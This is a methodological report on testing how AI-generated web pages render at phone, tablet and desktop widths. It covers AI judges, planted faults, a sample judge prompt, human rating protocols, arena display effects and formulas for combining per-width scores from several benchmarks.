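Before training, the model did best on faults that could be found in the code, such as hidden charges, and seems to have made little use of the screenshots. About a fifth of its answers were in the wrong format, and Mehta and colleagues counted these as reporting no violations, which accounts for part of its poor result.

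The untrained model scored zero on content that does not fit because it had not learned to use the evidence in the screenshots, not because their resolution was too low. The researchers reduced each screenshot from 1,200 pixels wide to 448, which turns 16-pixel text into 6-pixel text, but the trained model reached 92 per cent on images of the same size, so most of the evidence was still visible. The trained model's scores may overstate how well it would do on other pages, because another model checked the planted faults, no person labelled the test set, and the test faults came from the same process as the training faults. The model has four billion parameters, far fewer than the judges in the other studies, so its scores before training are not a guide to theirs.

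The nearest evidence on changing widths is from phone apps. *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 Android apps in split-screen and foldable modes, where an app has to adapt to a new window size. Cut-off text was 184 per cent more common than in full-screen mode. The system marks the app's interface elements on the screenshot so that the model can name the faulty one. The same method would suit web pages, because a program could look up the named element in the DOM and check the model's report.

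None of these studies reports how often a judge catches each type of breakpoint failure, such as collisions, protrusions and vanished elements. The newest judges they tested are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger models have come out since. Those newer models may well catch more of these failures, but a tester has to measure whether they do.

### Testing a judge with planted faults

A tester can fill this gap by breaking good pages on purpose, as Mehta and colleagues did, and counting how many of the faults the judge finds. On the example page, the faults could be:

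| Fault | How to plant it | Width | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page shrinks to fit the screen | delete the viewport meta tag | 390, in phone emulation | the phone screenshot |
| The navigation bar runs off the side | delete `flex-wrap: wrap` | 390 | the phone screenshot |
| The cards are too narrow to read comfortably | use three equal columns at every width | 390 | full-size segments |
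| The photograph is stretched | fix its height at 600 pixels | 390 | the phone screenshot |
| The third card is missing | hide it below 600 pixels | 390 | the phone screenshot and a list of the desktop content |
| The links cover the site's name | position them absolutely at the right | 500 | a screenshot at that width |
| The pinned bar covers the first cards | use two media queries that both apply at 600 | 600 | a screenshot at exactly 600 |

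Before using a page, the tester should confirm that the planted fault is visible and that the original page is sound. The tester should also include unaltered pages at the same widths to count false alarms. Fifty pages per fault give a rough estimate of the judge's recall. If the judge finds 40 of the 50, its true recall for that fault is probably between 67 and 89 per cent.

### A sample prompt

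The prompt below covers one width per call and includes no reference design. A program measures pixels, and the prompt omits its results so that the judge's answers provide separate evidence. The prompt lists the desktop content so that the judge can notice missing items.

Zhang and colleagues told their models that a change *may* have been made, because saying that there was one led the models to report more differences that didn't exist. The prompt therefore allows for a page with no faults. It also asks the judge to quote text near each fault instead of giving coordinates, because a program can find that text in the DOM. If `overflow: hidden` cuts off the second card and hides the third, the judge should answer "no" to questions 2 and 4. If the page has three narrow columns, it should answer "no" to question 6. Nobody has validated this prompt, so a tester should first try it on pages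 with planted faults.

```text
You are checking how a web page looks on {device}, which is {width} CSS pixels
wide. An AI model wrote the page for this request: {request}

Image 1 shows the whole page at a reduced size and is only for seeing the order of the content. The next images show the page at full size, from top to bottom. If the page has a menu button, the last image shows the menu open.

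On a desktop, the page contains these items:
{headings, links, buttons, form fields and images}

On a narrower screen, columns may stack and links may move into a menu. These changes are not faults, and the page may have no faults.

Answer each question with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". For every "no", give the
image number, quote the nearest text and describe what you see.

1. Can a visitor read all the text without zooming in?
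2. Are all words, buttons and form fields complete, with nothing cut off?
3. Are all items clear of one another, with nothing covering text or buttons?
4. Does every item in the desktop list appear on the page or in the open menu?
5. Do photographs and logos have natural proportions?
6. Does the layout suit this width, without large empty areas or columns that
   hold only a word or two per line?
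7. Can a visitor reach the main purpose of the page without a long scroll?

Then give one score:
5 = no faults
4 = small faults that few visitors would notice
3 = awkward in places, but visitors can read and use everything
2 = visitors can't read or use some of the content
1 = visitors can't read or use most of the page without zooming or scrolling
    sideways

Base the score on your answers. Don't estimate sizes in pixels, and ignore
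colours and other matters of style that don't depend on the width.
```

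## Asking people to judge

XCompat's F1 of 0.903 and the scores of the language models tested on the same pages depend on labels that two people gave to 2,032 pairs of renderings. Guo and colleagues chose annotators with at least four years' experience in front-end development and interface testing, and gave them a fixed procedure.

### Labelling a pair of renderings

The annotators applied their rules for judging a pair in a fixed order. They first checked whether both renderings came from the same device and, if not, whether the layout reflowed. They then looked for missing, overflowing or overlapping elements if the layout had reflowed, and for distortion if it had only shrunk.

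The table shows the verdicts for four versions of the example page on a phone, if a rater follows the steps to the letter.

| Version of the page | Does it reflow? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive original | yes, to one column | compatible |
| Third card hidden below 600 pixels | yes, to one column | incompatible, because a card is missing |
| Photograph with a fixed height of 600 pixels | yes, to one column | compatible, although the photograph is stretched |
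| No viewport meta tag | yes, to two columns | compatible, although the text is too small to read |

The stretched photograph and the tiny text both pass because question 3 does not cover them. The annotators recorded many failures of both kinds, so they seem to have used more judgment than the written steps require. A tester who reuses the procedure should check every phone rendering, whether or not it reflows, for content that is missing, cut off, overlapping, stretched or too small to read.

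Before the main round, the annotators labelled a sample of pairs to agree on what counted as a failure. They then labelled every pair independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. To sort the failures into types, they started with a list adapted from earlier research, refined it on a fifth of the failing pages, and added new types as they found them.

### How well the annotators agreed

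The share of pairs on which two people agree can look impressive even if they are guessing. About a quarter of the WebCompat pairs had real failures. Two people who each called a random quarter of the pairs incompatible would agree on 62.5 per cent of them (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.9506 on whether a pair was broken. Chance agreement was 0.625, so they must have disagreed on about 38 pairs and agreed on the rest, about 98 per cent.

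Many of these pairs were easy to judge, because five of the eight comparisons for each page were between desktop browsers, whose renderings nearly always match. But even if all 38 disagreements were on the 762 phone pairs, kappa for those pairs would be about 0.89.

The annotators agreed less on how a pair was broken, with a kappa of 0.825. Some of the types overlap. For example, if the side of a page is cut off, the cause could be a wrong initial scale or content that is too wide. The figure is also an average that counts rare types as much as common ones. Changes of colour or styling affected only about two pairs, so if one annotator noticed both and the other only one, kappa for that type would be 0.67. Agreement on the causes was higher, at 0.940, probably because the annotators could check the code, where a viewport meta tag is either present or not.

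A tester can therefore rely on the overall failure rate more than on the breakdown by type. If the breakdown matters, raters should mark where they see each fault so that someone can check it against the code.

High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, because both annotators learned from the same guide and could have missed the same things. They also worked from screenshots, and a monitor usually shows a phone screenshot larger than it appears on the phone. An iPhone 13's screen is about 6.5 centimetres wide, but a 390-pixel-wide screenshot of it takes up about 10 centimetres on a typical desktop monitor. Text that is hard to read on the phone may just look small on the monitor.

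### When the designer's intent is unknown

A rater can sometimes see that an image is cropped at phone width but not whether the designer intended it. Guo and colleagues counted a change in an element's size or appearance as a failure only when it caused abnormal distortion or lost styling. They still consider borderline cases subjective and advise interpreting the results for individual elements conservatively.

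Raters usually can't tell whether a crop was intended, because a generated page has no human designer to ask and the request that produced it rarely mentions cropping. They can instead judge what the reader loses. Cropping the sides of the example page's photograph on a phone does little harm if it shows a hotel under a wide sky, but the reader loses information if it shows five members of staff and the crop removes two of them.

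Raters also need a "can't tell" option. If they judge 30 out of 100 pages broken and can't decide about another 8, the tester should report a failure rate of 30 to 38 per cent. Giving raters more context can reduce undecided cases. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written critiques of web pages, gives its human reviewers a description of each page's purpose and intended interactions.

### What voters see in the arenas

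Public leaderboards collect preferences instead of fault reports. On WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024, a visitor types a request, tries the apps that two models write for it, and votes for the better one. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, collected more than 80,000 votes and has since built a successor, Code Arena. DesignArena's *Methodology* describes a tournament in which four models answer the same request and a visitor compares their designs two at a time.

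Expert studies can work similarly. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) collected 4,075 votes from designers, developers and researchers on 300 sites built by ten AI tools. Voters chose which of two projects they would be more likely to deliver to a client, with no ties allowed.

The table shows what the organisers state about the display.

| Platform or study | How people see the pages | Viewport width | Switching device or resizing | Instructions about phones |
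|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDev Arena | two live apps | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Code Arena | two live previews, both of which the voter must open | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| DesignArena | two designs side by side | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| UI-Bench | two pages side by side, each of which the voter must view in full-screen mode | not stated | not stated | not stated |
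| *UXBench* | a live page | not stated | reviewers can switch the device | check the phone version when relevant, and before giving ratings for mobile use |

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their findings reflect desktop layouts and may not apply to phones. They list weak responsiveness among the faults of the lower-ranked tools but do not explain how they checked it.

One of Code Arena's criteria is whether an app is "clear, responsive, and intuitive". Arena does not define "responsive", which could refer to the layout or to how quickly the app reacts. Code Arena also gives each app a shareable preview link. A voter could presumably open it on a phone, but Arena does not suggest this in its instructions.

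WebDev Arena's instructions to the models do not mention phones either. They require each model to style its app with Tailwind, a set of ready-made style classes, and forbid arbitrary sizes such as a height of 600 pixels. This ban may prevent some of the fixed-size faults common in WebCompat.

### How the display affects the vote

If voters compare the responsive example page with its fixed-column version in a 1,440-pixel window, where the two look identical, each should get about half the votes, however badly the fixed-column version breaks on a phone. Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of that even split more precise.

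A side-by-side display can change which layout people see, because media queries in a framed page respond to the width of the frame, not of the browser window. Willison's blog post *WebDev Arena* describes the site's two iframes, which are frames that each hold a separate web page. If a 1,440-pixel window has 16-pixel gaps beside and between two frames, each frame is 696 pixels wide, and the example page shows its two-column tablet layout. A 260-pixel sidebar for the conversation would shrink each frame to 566 pixels, and the page would switch to its phone layout. Both frames would show the desktop layout only in a window at least 2,048 pixels wide.

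The arenas do not publish their frame widths, so these figures are only illustrations, but two voters can see different layouts of the same page if their windows differ in size. The two competing pages can also have different breakpoints. At 696 pixels, one may have switched to a plain single column while the other still has a fuller layout, and a voter who thinks both are desktop layouts may prefer the fuller one.

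Narrow frames can expose some faults by accident. In a 696-pixel frame, the fixed-column page cuts off part of the second card and hides the third. Voters viewing the page full-screen on a desktop monitor, as in UI-Bench, would not see this fault. A missing viewport meta tag does not show in a frame of any width, because browsers apply the tag only to the outermost page. Even a voter using the arena on a phone would not see the framed page shrink.

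Arena acknowledges that interface changes can alter how people vote, and says it measures such effects before adopting a change. It also records the model version, response time and "environment" with each vote, but does not say whether the environment includes the frame width. If it does, Arena could check whether a model wins more often in wide frames than in narrow ones.

Letting voters reject both apps does not solve the problem, because a voter who sees two sound desktop layouts has no reason to reject them. On WebDev Arena, 18 per cent of votes were "both bad", which Arena attributes largely to apps with missing software packages or code errors.

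### Ratings of the same site on different devices

People may rate a page lower on a phone than on a desktop for reasons other than layout, such as slower typing or a screen that shows less at once. A phone rating is therefore most useful when compared with phone ratings of other pages.

In *The Effect of Multi-Device Design on Website Efficiency and User Preference*, Heath (2017) compared three design approaches on desktops, tablets and phones. Ten people searched for information on eight mock news sites, then rated each one. No approach was clearly best. On the desktop, participants disliked the layout designed for phones, though they were most efficient with it. The sample is small and the sites were handmade, but the result is a good reason to treat whether a page works and whether people like it as separate questions.

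### A protocol for human raters

For a set of generated pages, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the widths in advance, for example 390, 768 and 1,440 pixels, and add any width where a program has found a possible fault.
2. Show one live page at a time, in random order and without the model's name. Use phone emulation for the phone width, not a narrow frame.
3. Ask whether anything is broken at this width: missing, cut off, overlapping, stretched or too small to read. The rater answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell" and marks the place.
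4. Only then ask how good the page is, or which of two pages is better at the same width.
5. Have two people judge each page independently at each width, and calculate kappa separately for each width.
6. Repeat a sample of the phone judgments on real phones.

Several studies have used parts of this protocol. Six people who worked on *Paper2Web* (2025), a project that turns research papers into websites, rated its sites. They all saw the same version of each rendering and scored each quality independently. Without a fixed display, two raters can disagree because their windows have different widths.

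Live pages are better than screenshots because raters can open menus and scroll. *PerceptUI* (2026) tested how well AI models could use screenshots alone to predict which generated websites people preferred. All the models had low agreement with people, and the study suggests that some preferences depend on how a site behaves and how well it does its task.

The question about breakage comes first because a rater who has already chosen a favourite may be reluctant to call it broken. *Proteus* (2026), a system that adapts desktop charts for phones, used this order in a study with 12 participants. They first judged whether each chart had rendered properly and then rated its quality from 1 to 7, with failed charts getting 0. The first check covered only errors, blank screens and obviously incomplete charts. A test of responsive layout needs a broader check and should record breakage separately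 from quality, because an average score of 3 could come from several mediocre pages or from a mixture of excellent and broken ones.

To catch missing content, the rater can judge the phone page first, then look at the desktop version and report anything they couldn't find on the phone. If they saw the desktop page first, they would find it harder to notice that, say, an unlabelled menu button is confusing to a new visitor.

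The two kinds of question may also need different judges. Experienced developers are a good choice for finding faults, but Jung and colleagues warn that experts' taste only moderately matches that of ordinary users. A tester who wants to know which page visitors would prefer should ask ordinary phone users.

Two raters judging 100 pages at three widths would make 600 judgments, which would take ten hours in total at a minute each. Jung and colleagues divided their voting into sessions of 30 and recommended a day between sessions to keep voters attentive. At 30 judgments per session, each rater would need ten sessions.

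The sample on real phones can be much smaller. If the verdicts from emulation and from real phones match on all 30 randomly chosen pages, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 10 per cent. With 60 pages, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. Where the verdicts differ, the tester should use the one from the real phone and look for the cause, such as a toolbar that covers a button. The same cause may affect pages outside the sample.

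## Combining the widths into one score

Suppose a judge scores two generated pages from 0 to 100 at three widths. Page A gets 90 on a desktop, 60 on a tablet and 20 on a phone. Page B gets 75, 72 and 70. Which page ranks higher depends on how the tester combines the scores. In the table, *d*, *t* and *p* are the desktop, tablet and phone scores.

| Method | Formula | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|---|
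| Equal mean | (d + t + p) / 3 | 56.7 | 72.3 |
| Weighted mean, mostly desktop | 0.8d + 0.1t + 0.1p | 80.0 | 74.2 |
| Minimum | min(d, t, p) | 20 | 70 |
| Gate at 50, then equal mean | (d + t + p) / 3 if all three are at least 50, otherwise "fail" | fail | 72.3 |
| Separate responsiveness score | d for appearance, (t + p) / 2 for responsiveness | 90 and 40 | 75 and 71 |
| No combination | d, t, p | 90, 60, 20 | 75, 72, 70 |

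### What each formula assumes

The equal mean assumes that all three devices matter equally and that a point gained on one makes up for a point lost on another. But someone who opens page A on a phone gets no benefit from its excellent desktop layout. A weighted mean lets some devices count more, but a good desktop score can still make up for a bad phone score.

Taking the minimum rates a page by its worst rendering. A page that works badly on phones therefore gets a low combined score, but improvements at widths other than the worst one don't change it. If a fix to page A's tablet layout raised that score from 60 to 90, the minimum would still be 20.

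Using a gate assumes that a page scoring below some level on one device has failed, however well it scores on the others. Among pages that pass, a high score on one device can still make up for a lower score on another. The result depends on where the tester sets the gate. A gate set above 20 but no higher than 70 rejects page A and accepts page B, while a gate at 71 rejects both.

A separate responsiveness score keeps the phone and tablet results visible, but a benchmark that ranks pages still has to combine it with the other scores. If appearance and responsiveness count equally, the desktop result makes up half of the total and the phone and tablet results a quarter each. Page A then scores 65 and page B scores 73.

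Reporting the three scores separately requires no assumption about their relative importance. Here it shows that neither page is better at every width. But it doesn't rank the pages, and readers who want a winner may compare only the first column. Testers who publish a combined score should print the separate scores beside it, because nobody can tell from a mean of 56.7 that page A hardly works on a phone.

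### Weights from traffic or from the task

If each weight is the share of visits from that device, the weighted mean is the average score per visit. For a restaurant's site with 70 per cent of its visits from phones, 5 per cent from tablets and 25 per cent from desktops, page A would score 39.5 and page B 71.4. For an accounting tool with 90 per cent of its visits from desktops and 5 per cent from each of the others, page A would score 85 and page B 74.6, so page B is better for the restaurant and page A is better for the accounting tool.

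A newly generated page has no visitors, so the tester has to take each width's share of visits from a similar site or estimate it from the request. For a page that shows a boarding pass at the airport, the phone score should get nearly all the weight, whatever the average website's traffic looks like. Past traffic can also mislead, because a broken phone layout drives phone users away, and their lower share of visits then seems to justify giving the phone a low weight.

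The tester often doesn't need exact shares. Page A beats page B only when

15 × desktop weight > 12 × tablet weight + 50 × phone weight

where 15, 12 and 50 are the differences between the pages' scores on each device. If the tablet and phone share the remaining weight equally, page A wins once the desktop has more than about 67 per cent. If nobody uses a tablet, the desktop needs 77 per cent. Page B is therefore the better choice for any site that gets at least a quarter of its visits from phones.

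The same calculation works for published results. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* compares several tools on the static pages of Vision2Web. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the model, the coding agent Claude Code scored 65.7 on desktop, 53.2 on tablet and 50.1 on phone. The study's own system, VisStateCoder, scored 62.8, 60.2 and 60.3. If tablet and phone have equal weights, Claude Code has the higher combined score only when desktop makes up more than 75 per cent of the total weight.

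### Pooling screenshots can change the weights

Vision2Web pools the scores of all the design images at each level of difficulty. For static pages this is the same as the equal mean, because each task has one design per device. Its interactive sites have different numbers of designs, 5.9 on average, so a site with eight designs counts twice as much as a site with four.

Pooling causes more trouble when the tester chooses widths around each page's breakpoints. The 11-width plan for the example page with the long navigation bar has two widths below 600 pixels, six from 600 to 999, and three from 1,000 up. A plain average of all 11 would give the middle range 55 per cent of the weight and phones 18 per cent. A page with other breakpoints would have different weights, so the two pages' scores would not be comparable.

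The tester can avoid this by averaging within each range before combining the three averages. A fault that appears at only one of the six middle widths can then lower the final score by at most 5.6 points, so the tester should also list such faults separately.

An equal mean can also count the same fault twice when two widths are similar. If the tester added a second phone, 412 pixels wide, page A would probably score about 20 on that too. Its mean would fall from 56.7 over three renderings to 47.5 over four, although the tester had learned almost nothing new.

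Scores on very different devices can be closely related too. In He and colleagues' Vision2Web results, ten combinations of a model and a coding agent scored above 40 on desktop pages. Across those ten, the correlation between the desktop and phone averages is 0.93, so most choices of weights would rank the combinations in much the same order. Their phone averages were still 5 to 15 points lower than their desktop averages, so the desktop score alone would overstate how well the pages work. An individual page's scores may differ much more between devices than these averages do.

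### Responsiveness as one quality among several

*OpenSkillEval* gives each website five scores: visual design, responsiveness, and the shares of navigation, interaction and data-display tests that the site passes. It converts the three pass rates to the 1-to-5 scale of the other two scores by multiplying them by 4 and adding 1, so a pass rate of 99 per cent becomes 4.96.

The published averages for websites are all within 0.04 points of an equal mean of the five scores, so responsiveness counts for about a fifth of the average. A site with a 1 for responsiveness and a perfect 5 in everything else would average 4.2 out of 5, a high score for a site that people can hardly use on a phone. The benchmark's overall score also averages websites with four other kinds of task, so responsiveness counts for about 4 per cent of that score.

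Equal weights don't give the five scores equal influence on the ranking. Eight of the ten agents scored between 4.93 and 4.98 for navigation, so that score does little to separate them. Responsiveness and visual design scores each vary by more than half a point, so they account for more of the differences between agents.

WebCoderBench corrects for such differences in spread. Liu and colleagues convert each metric to a z-score, which is (page's score − average score) / standard deviation. They then average each model's z-scores for each metric, multiply each average by the metric's weight, and add the results. This prevents a metric from dominating just because its scores vary more.

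A z-score measures how a page compares with the other pages tested, not whether it works. Suppose every page scores either 100 or 0 for mobile compatibility. If one page in five scores 0, the average is 80 and the standard deviation is 40, so a broken page has a z-score of −2. If four pages in five score 0, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is still 40, so the same broken page has a z-score of only −0.5. A tester who uses z-scores should also publish the original scores.

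### How a survey gave mobile compatibility a small weight

The weights in WebCoderBench come from a survey of people at the researchers' industrial partner. Respondents ranked nine aspects of a web application by importance, then ranked the metrics within each aspect. Liu and colleagues received 899 responses and kept the 141 that took more than two minutes. These came from 39 operations staff, 23 developers, 22 legal staff, 21 data scientists, 19 product managers, 15 quality-assurance staff and 2 designers.

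The researchers turned the rankings into weights with a Borda count, which gives an aspect more points the higher each person ranks it. An aspect's weight is its share of all the points. Doing what the user asked for got the highest weight, 13.8 per cent, and visual quality the lowest, 9.0 per cent. Accessibility, which includes mobile compatibility, got 9.9 per cent. Accessibility's weight varied little by occupation, from 8.7 per cent among developers to 11.1 per cent among designers.

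These weights are close together partly because of the method. The published percentages fit a scale of 8 points for first place down to 0 for last, 36 points in all, so even an aspect that everyone ranked first would get only 22 per cent. Accessibility's 9.9 per cent means it ranked between fifth and sixth on average. The survey also gave respondents no way to say that a page is worthless if it fails on a phone.

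The questionnaire did not ask respondents to rank phones against the other eight aspects. It described accessibility as whether a page benefits disabled people and displays correctly on different devices and browsers. Mobile compatibility, measured by horizontal overflow, is one of three accessibility metrics. The published z-scores and weighted results imply that this metric counts for about 3.9 per cent of the total.

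Because the weight is so small, a model can come first overall despite poor phone layouts. GPT-5-High did so with the lowest accessibility score of the 14 systems. Its total was 13.8, ahead of GLM-4.5 with 11.8, on a scale where 100 is one standard deviation. Its mobile result lowered its total by only about 1.1 points.

If the other weights kept their proportions, GLM-4.5 would overtake GPT-5-High once the mobile metric counted for about 12 per cent of the score, three times its current weight. GPT-5-Codex-High, the best model on phones, would overtake GPT-5-High at about 25 per cent. The owner of a site with many phone visitors could easily justify a weight that high, and so should not choose a model from the overall ranking alone.

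### When one failure decides the result

Guo and colleagues fail a page in WebCompat if any one of its eight comparisons fails, and XCompat combines its two modules the same way. Both rules are equivalent to taking the minimum of pass/fail scores. They make real failures harder to miss, but each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

XCompat raised false alarms on 2.6 per cent of the sound pairs in the test set. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly fail 19 per cent of sound pages with eight comparisons per page, and 25 per cent with eleven. The true figures are probably lower, because false alarms on the same page often have the same cause. A tester who uses this rule should measure false alarms per page as well as per comparison.

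The minimum has a similar problem when the scores contain random errors. Suppose a page deserves 70 at every width, but the judge's scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10. The mean will be 70 on average, however many widths the tester uses. The minimum of three scores will average about 62, and the minimum of eleven about 54. A page with more breakpoints would lose points just because the tester checked it at more widths.

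A tester who compares pages by their minimum score should use the same number of widths for each page. Averaging four independent judgments per width halves the random error and raises the minimum of the three averages to about 66. Averaging does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

A gate can also reject good pages by chance. If page B's true scores are 75, 72 and 70, and the judge's errors are as large as before, a gate at 50 would reject it about 4 per cent of the time. A gate at 65 would reject it 56 per cent of the time, even though all three true scores are above 65.

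A gate based on specific faults is therefore safer than one based on a judge's overall score. For example, a page could fail if a phone user can't read the main text or reach an important button. A program or a person can check each reported fault before rejecting the page. The judge's scores are then needed only to rank the pages that pass.

### What to do when a rendering is missing

Suppose page A times out on the phone, so it has a desktop score of 90, a tablet score of 60 and no phone score. If the tester leaves out the missing score, page A averages 75, which is higher than page B's average and higher than page A's own average when its phone score was 20. If the tester counts the missing score as 0, page A averages 50.

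Vision2Web's evaluator gives a project 0 on all its designs if it fails to deploy within ten minutes. This penalises real failures, but it combines deployment failures and design failures in one score. In Claude Code, Seed-1.8-VL averaged 18.0 on static pages and GPT-5 averaged 43.1. But only 43 per cent of Seed-1.8-VL's projects deployed, compared with 97 per cent of GPT-5's. Among pages that deployed, the averages were about 42 and 44 respectively, so nearly all of the gap came from deployment.

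The zeros also shrink the gap between devices. Seed-1.8-VL's published scores are 20.1 on desktop and 15.3 on phone, a gap of about 5 points. Among the pages that deployed, the gap was about 11 points. Vision2Web publishes deployment rates alongside the scores, so readers can separate the two effects.

WebCoderBench leaves out any result it can't score, because zeros would distort the z-scores. This makes little difference for the mobile metric, since no model had more than 31 missing results out of 1,572. But some pages in the benchmark couldn't be scored because they never finished loading, which a visitor would count as a failure.

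Leaving pages out had a much larger effect in WebCompat, where Guo and colleagues discarded nearly half of the generated pages. The main analysis includes only 19 of v0's pages. If the researchers' test set took a similar share from each generator, about 24 of v0's 60 pages passed the filter. Counting all its discarded pages as failures would raise v0's failure rate from 26 per cent to about 70 per cent. That would be too harsh, since the filter also removed pages for having collapsible menus, but it shows how much the published rate depends on which pages the researchers kept.

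When a rendering fails, the tester should try again and then load a simple page known to work in the same browser. If the simple page loads and the generated page still doesn't, the generated page should get 0 at that width. If neither loads, the tester should repair the set-up and render the generated page again before calculating its score.

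## Does scoring at one width reward desktop-only pages?

A tester can avoid the trouble of combining widths by scoring every page at 1,440 pixels and ignoring the rest. The usual objection is that this rewards desktop-only pages. The objection contains three claims:

1. A desktop score misses failures on phones.
2. It ranks models differently from a score that covers several widths.
3. Training models on desktop scores, or choosing pages by them, leads to more desktop-only pages.

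Each claim can be true without the next. For example, if every model's pages failed equally often on phones, a desktop score would miss all those failures but could still rank the models correctly.

### What a desktop score misses

Scores based only on desktop screenshots miss phone failures almost by definition. The only open question is how many go unnoticed, and in WebCompat nearly all of them did.

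A judge that also reads the code could do better, because it can detect a missing viewport meta tag or a row of fixed widths. A desktop score can also help predict phone results, as the closely related averages in Vision2Web suggest, but this is more useful for ranking models than for checking a particular page.

### Judged quality and failure rates in WebCompat

Guo and colleagues counted failures and also scored how well each generator reproduced the original pages. They used several similarity measures and a multimodal model that rated overall interface quality out of 15. The table shows that rating beside the failure rate. The last column shows the rating with every failing page counted as zero. This calculation assumes that a generator's failing and sound pages have equal desktop quality.

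| Generator | Judged quality | Rank on quality | Failure rate | Rank on compatibility | Quality with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.424 | 1 | 42% | 2 | 5.4 |
| DCGen with Gemini 3 Flash | 9.167 | 2 | 50% | 4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.558 | 3 | 100% | 8 | 0 |
| DCGen with GPT-5.1 | 7.714 | 4 | 93% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Cursor | 7.286 | 5 | 79% | 5 | 1.6 |
| v0 | 6.895 | 6 | 26% | 1 | 5.1 |
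| DCGen with GPT-4 | 6.360 | 7 | 84% | 6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.174 | 8 | 43% | 3 | 3.5 |

GPT-5.1 came third on quality, although all 43 of its pages had at least one failure. v0 came sixth but had the lowest failure rate. Scoring failing pages as zero would move v0 to second and GPT-5.1 to last.

If *d* is the difference between a generator's two ranks and *n* is the number of generators, Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings is

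ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 90) / (8 × 63) = −0.07

So there is practically no relationship between the rankings in this sample. But with only eight systems, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.7, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible. Leaving out one generator at a time gives correlations from −0.43 (without Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.14 (without v0). The eight systems are also not independent, because three models appear twice, once prompted directly and once through DCGen.

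Other measures of visual similarity do no better. Their correlations with compatibility range from −0.36 for CLIP, which compares images by their general content, to 0.07 for a measure of how many blocks of the page match. The highest correlation, 0.62, is for a measure that compares code structure. This would make sense if pages that copy the original's structure also copy its responsive rules. But with eight systems, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and one fairly high value among nine measures is not surprising.

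Guo and colleagues conclude that fidelity scores correlate only weakly with compatibility, which is a fair description of their sample. The results for GPT-5.1 and v0 show that ranking models by a desktop score can be very misleading, but they don't show how often this happens.

### When models receive phone designs

Vision2Web, from March 2026, gives a different picture. He and colleagues supplied designs for desktop, tablet and phone, and tested eight models in two coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code. These are the scores of the five strongest models on static pages:

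| Agent | Model | Desktop | Tablet | Phone | Equal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Gemini 3 Pro | 63.3 | 55.8 | 48.3 | 55.8 |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.9 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 53.4 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3 Flash | 53.0 | 46.2 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 44.4 | 47.1 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 49.0 | 44.6 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro | 59.2 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 52.3 |
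| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2 | 50.4 | 46.8 | 50.5 |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.5 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5 | 45.3 | 44.2 | 39.9 | 43.1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7 | 38.6 | 36.7 | 40.0 |

Every model in the table scored lower on phones than on desktops. Under OpenHands, Gemini 3 Pro fell by 15 points, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from 4.4 points to 0.6. Yet the only change in the ranking was a swap between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were 0.1 points apart on phones.

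Under Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 overtook Gemini 3 Pro on phones by 46.8 to 46.2, and GPT-5 overtook Gemini 3 Flash by 0.2 points. The change at the top may reflect deployment rates rather than layout, because projects that failed to deploy scored zero, and 94 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's projects deployed, compared with 92 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's. Among the pages that deployed, Gemini 3 Pro was still narrowly ahead on phones, averaging about 50.2 to Claude Opus 4.5's 49.8.

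With both agents, the desktop score alone ranks all eight models in the same order as the equally weighted mean of their phone, tablet and desktop scores. A tester who only needed to rank these models could have tested them at desktop width alone.

Some of the drop in phone scores may also come from the difficulty of copying a long picture, so the scores don't directly measure broken layouts. In work by He and colleagues, scores fell as the design images got larger and denser, and a phone design is usually very long.

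### Newer results from October 2026

*State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements*, published in October 2026, ran six tools on the same static pages. Each tool used the same five models in turn. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the results were:

| Tool | Desktop | Tablet | Phone | Equal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 65.7 | 53.2 | 50.1 | 56.3 |
| VisStateCoder (the study's own system) | 62.8 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 61.1 |
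| WebVIA | 60.8 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 60.8 |
| UICopilot | 60.2 | 59.3 | 58.4 | 59.3 |
| UIOrchestra | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 61.0 |
| ScreenCoder | 8.3 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 9.2 |

Here the ranking depends heavily on the width. Claude Code ranks first on desktop but fifth on phones and on the equal mean. With GPT-5.1, UICopilot ranks first on desktop but fourth on the other two measures. VisStateCoder has the best equal mean with all five models but the best desktop score with only three of them.

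One of the study's experiments shows how a developer who looked only at desktop scores could underestimate an improvement. VisStateCoder keeps a record of which files produce which parts of the design. Without that record, its desktop score with Gemini 3 Flash fell by 5.9 points and its phone score by 23.3. The phone loss was also larger with three of the other four models.

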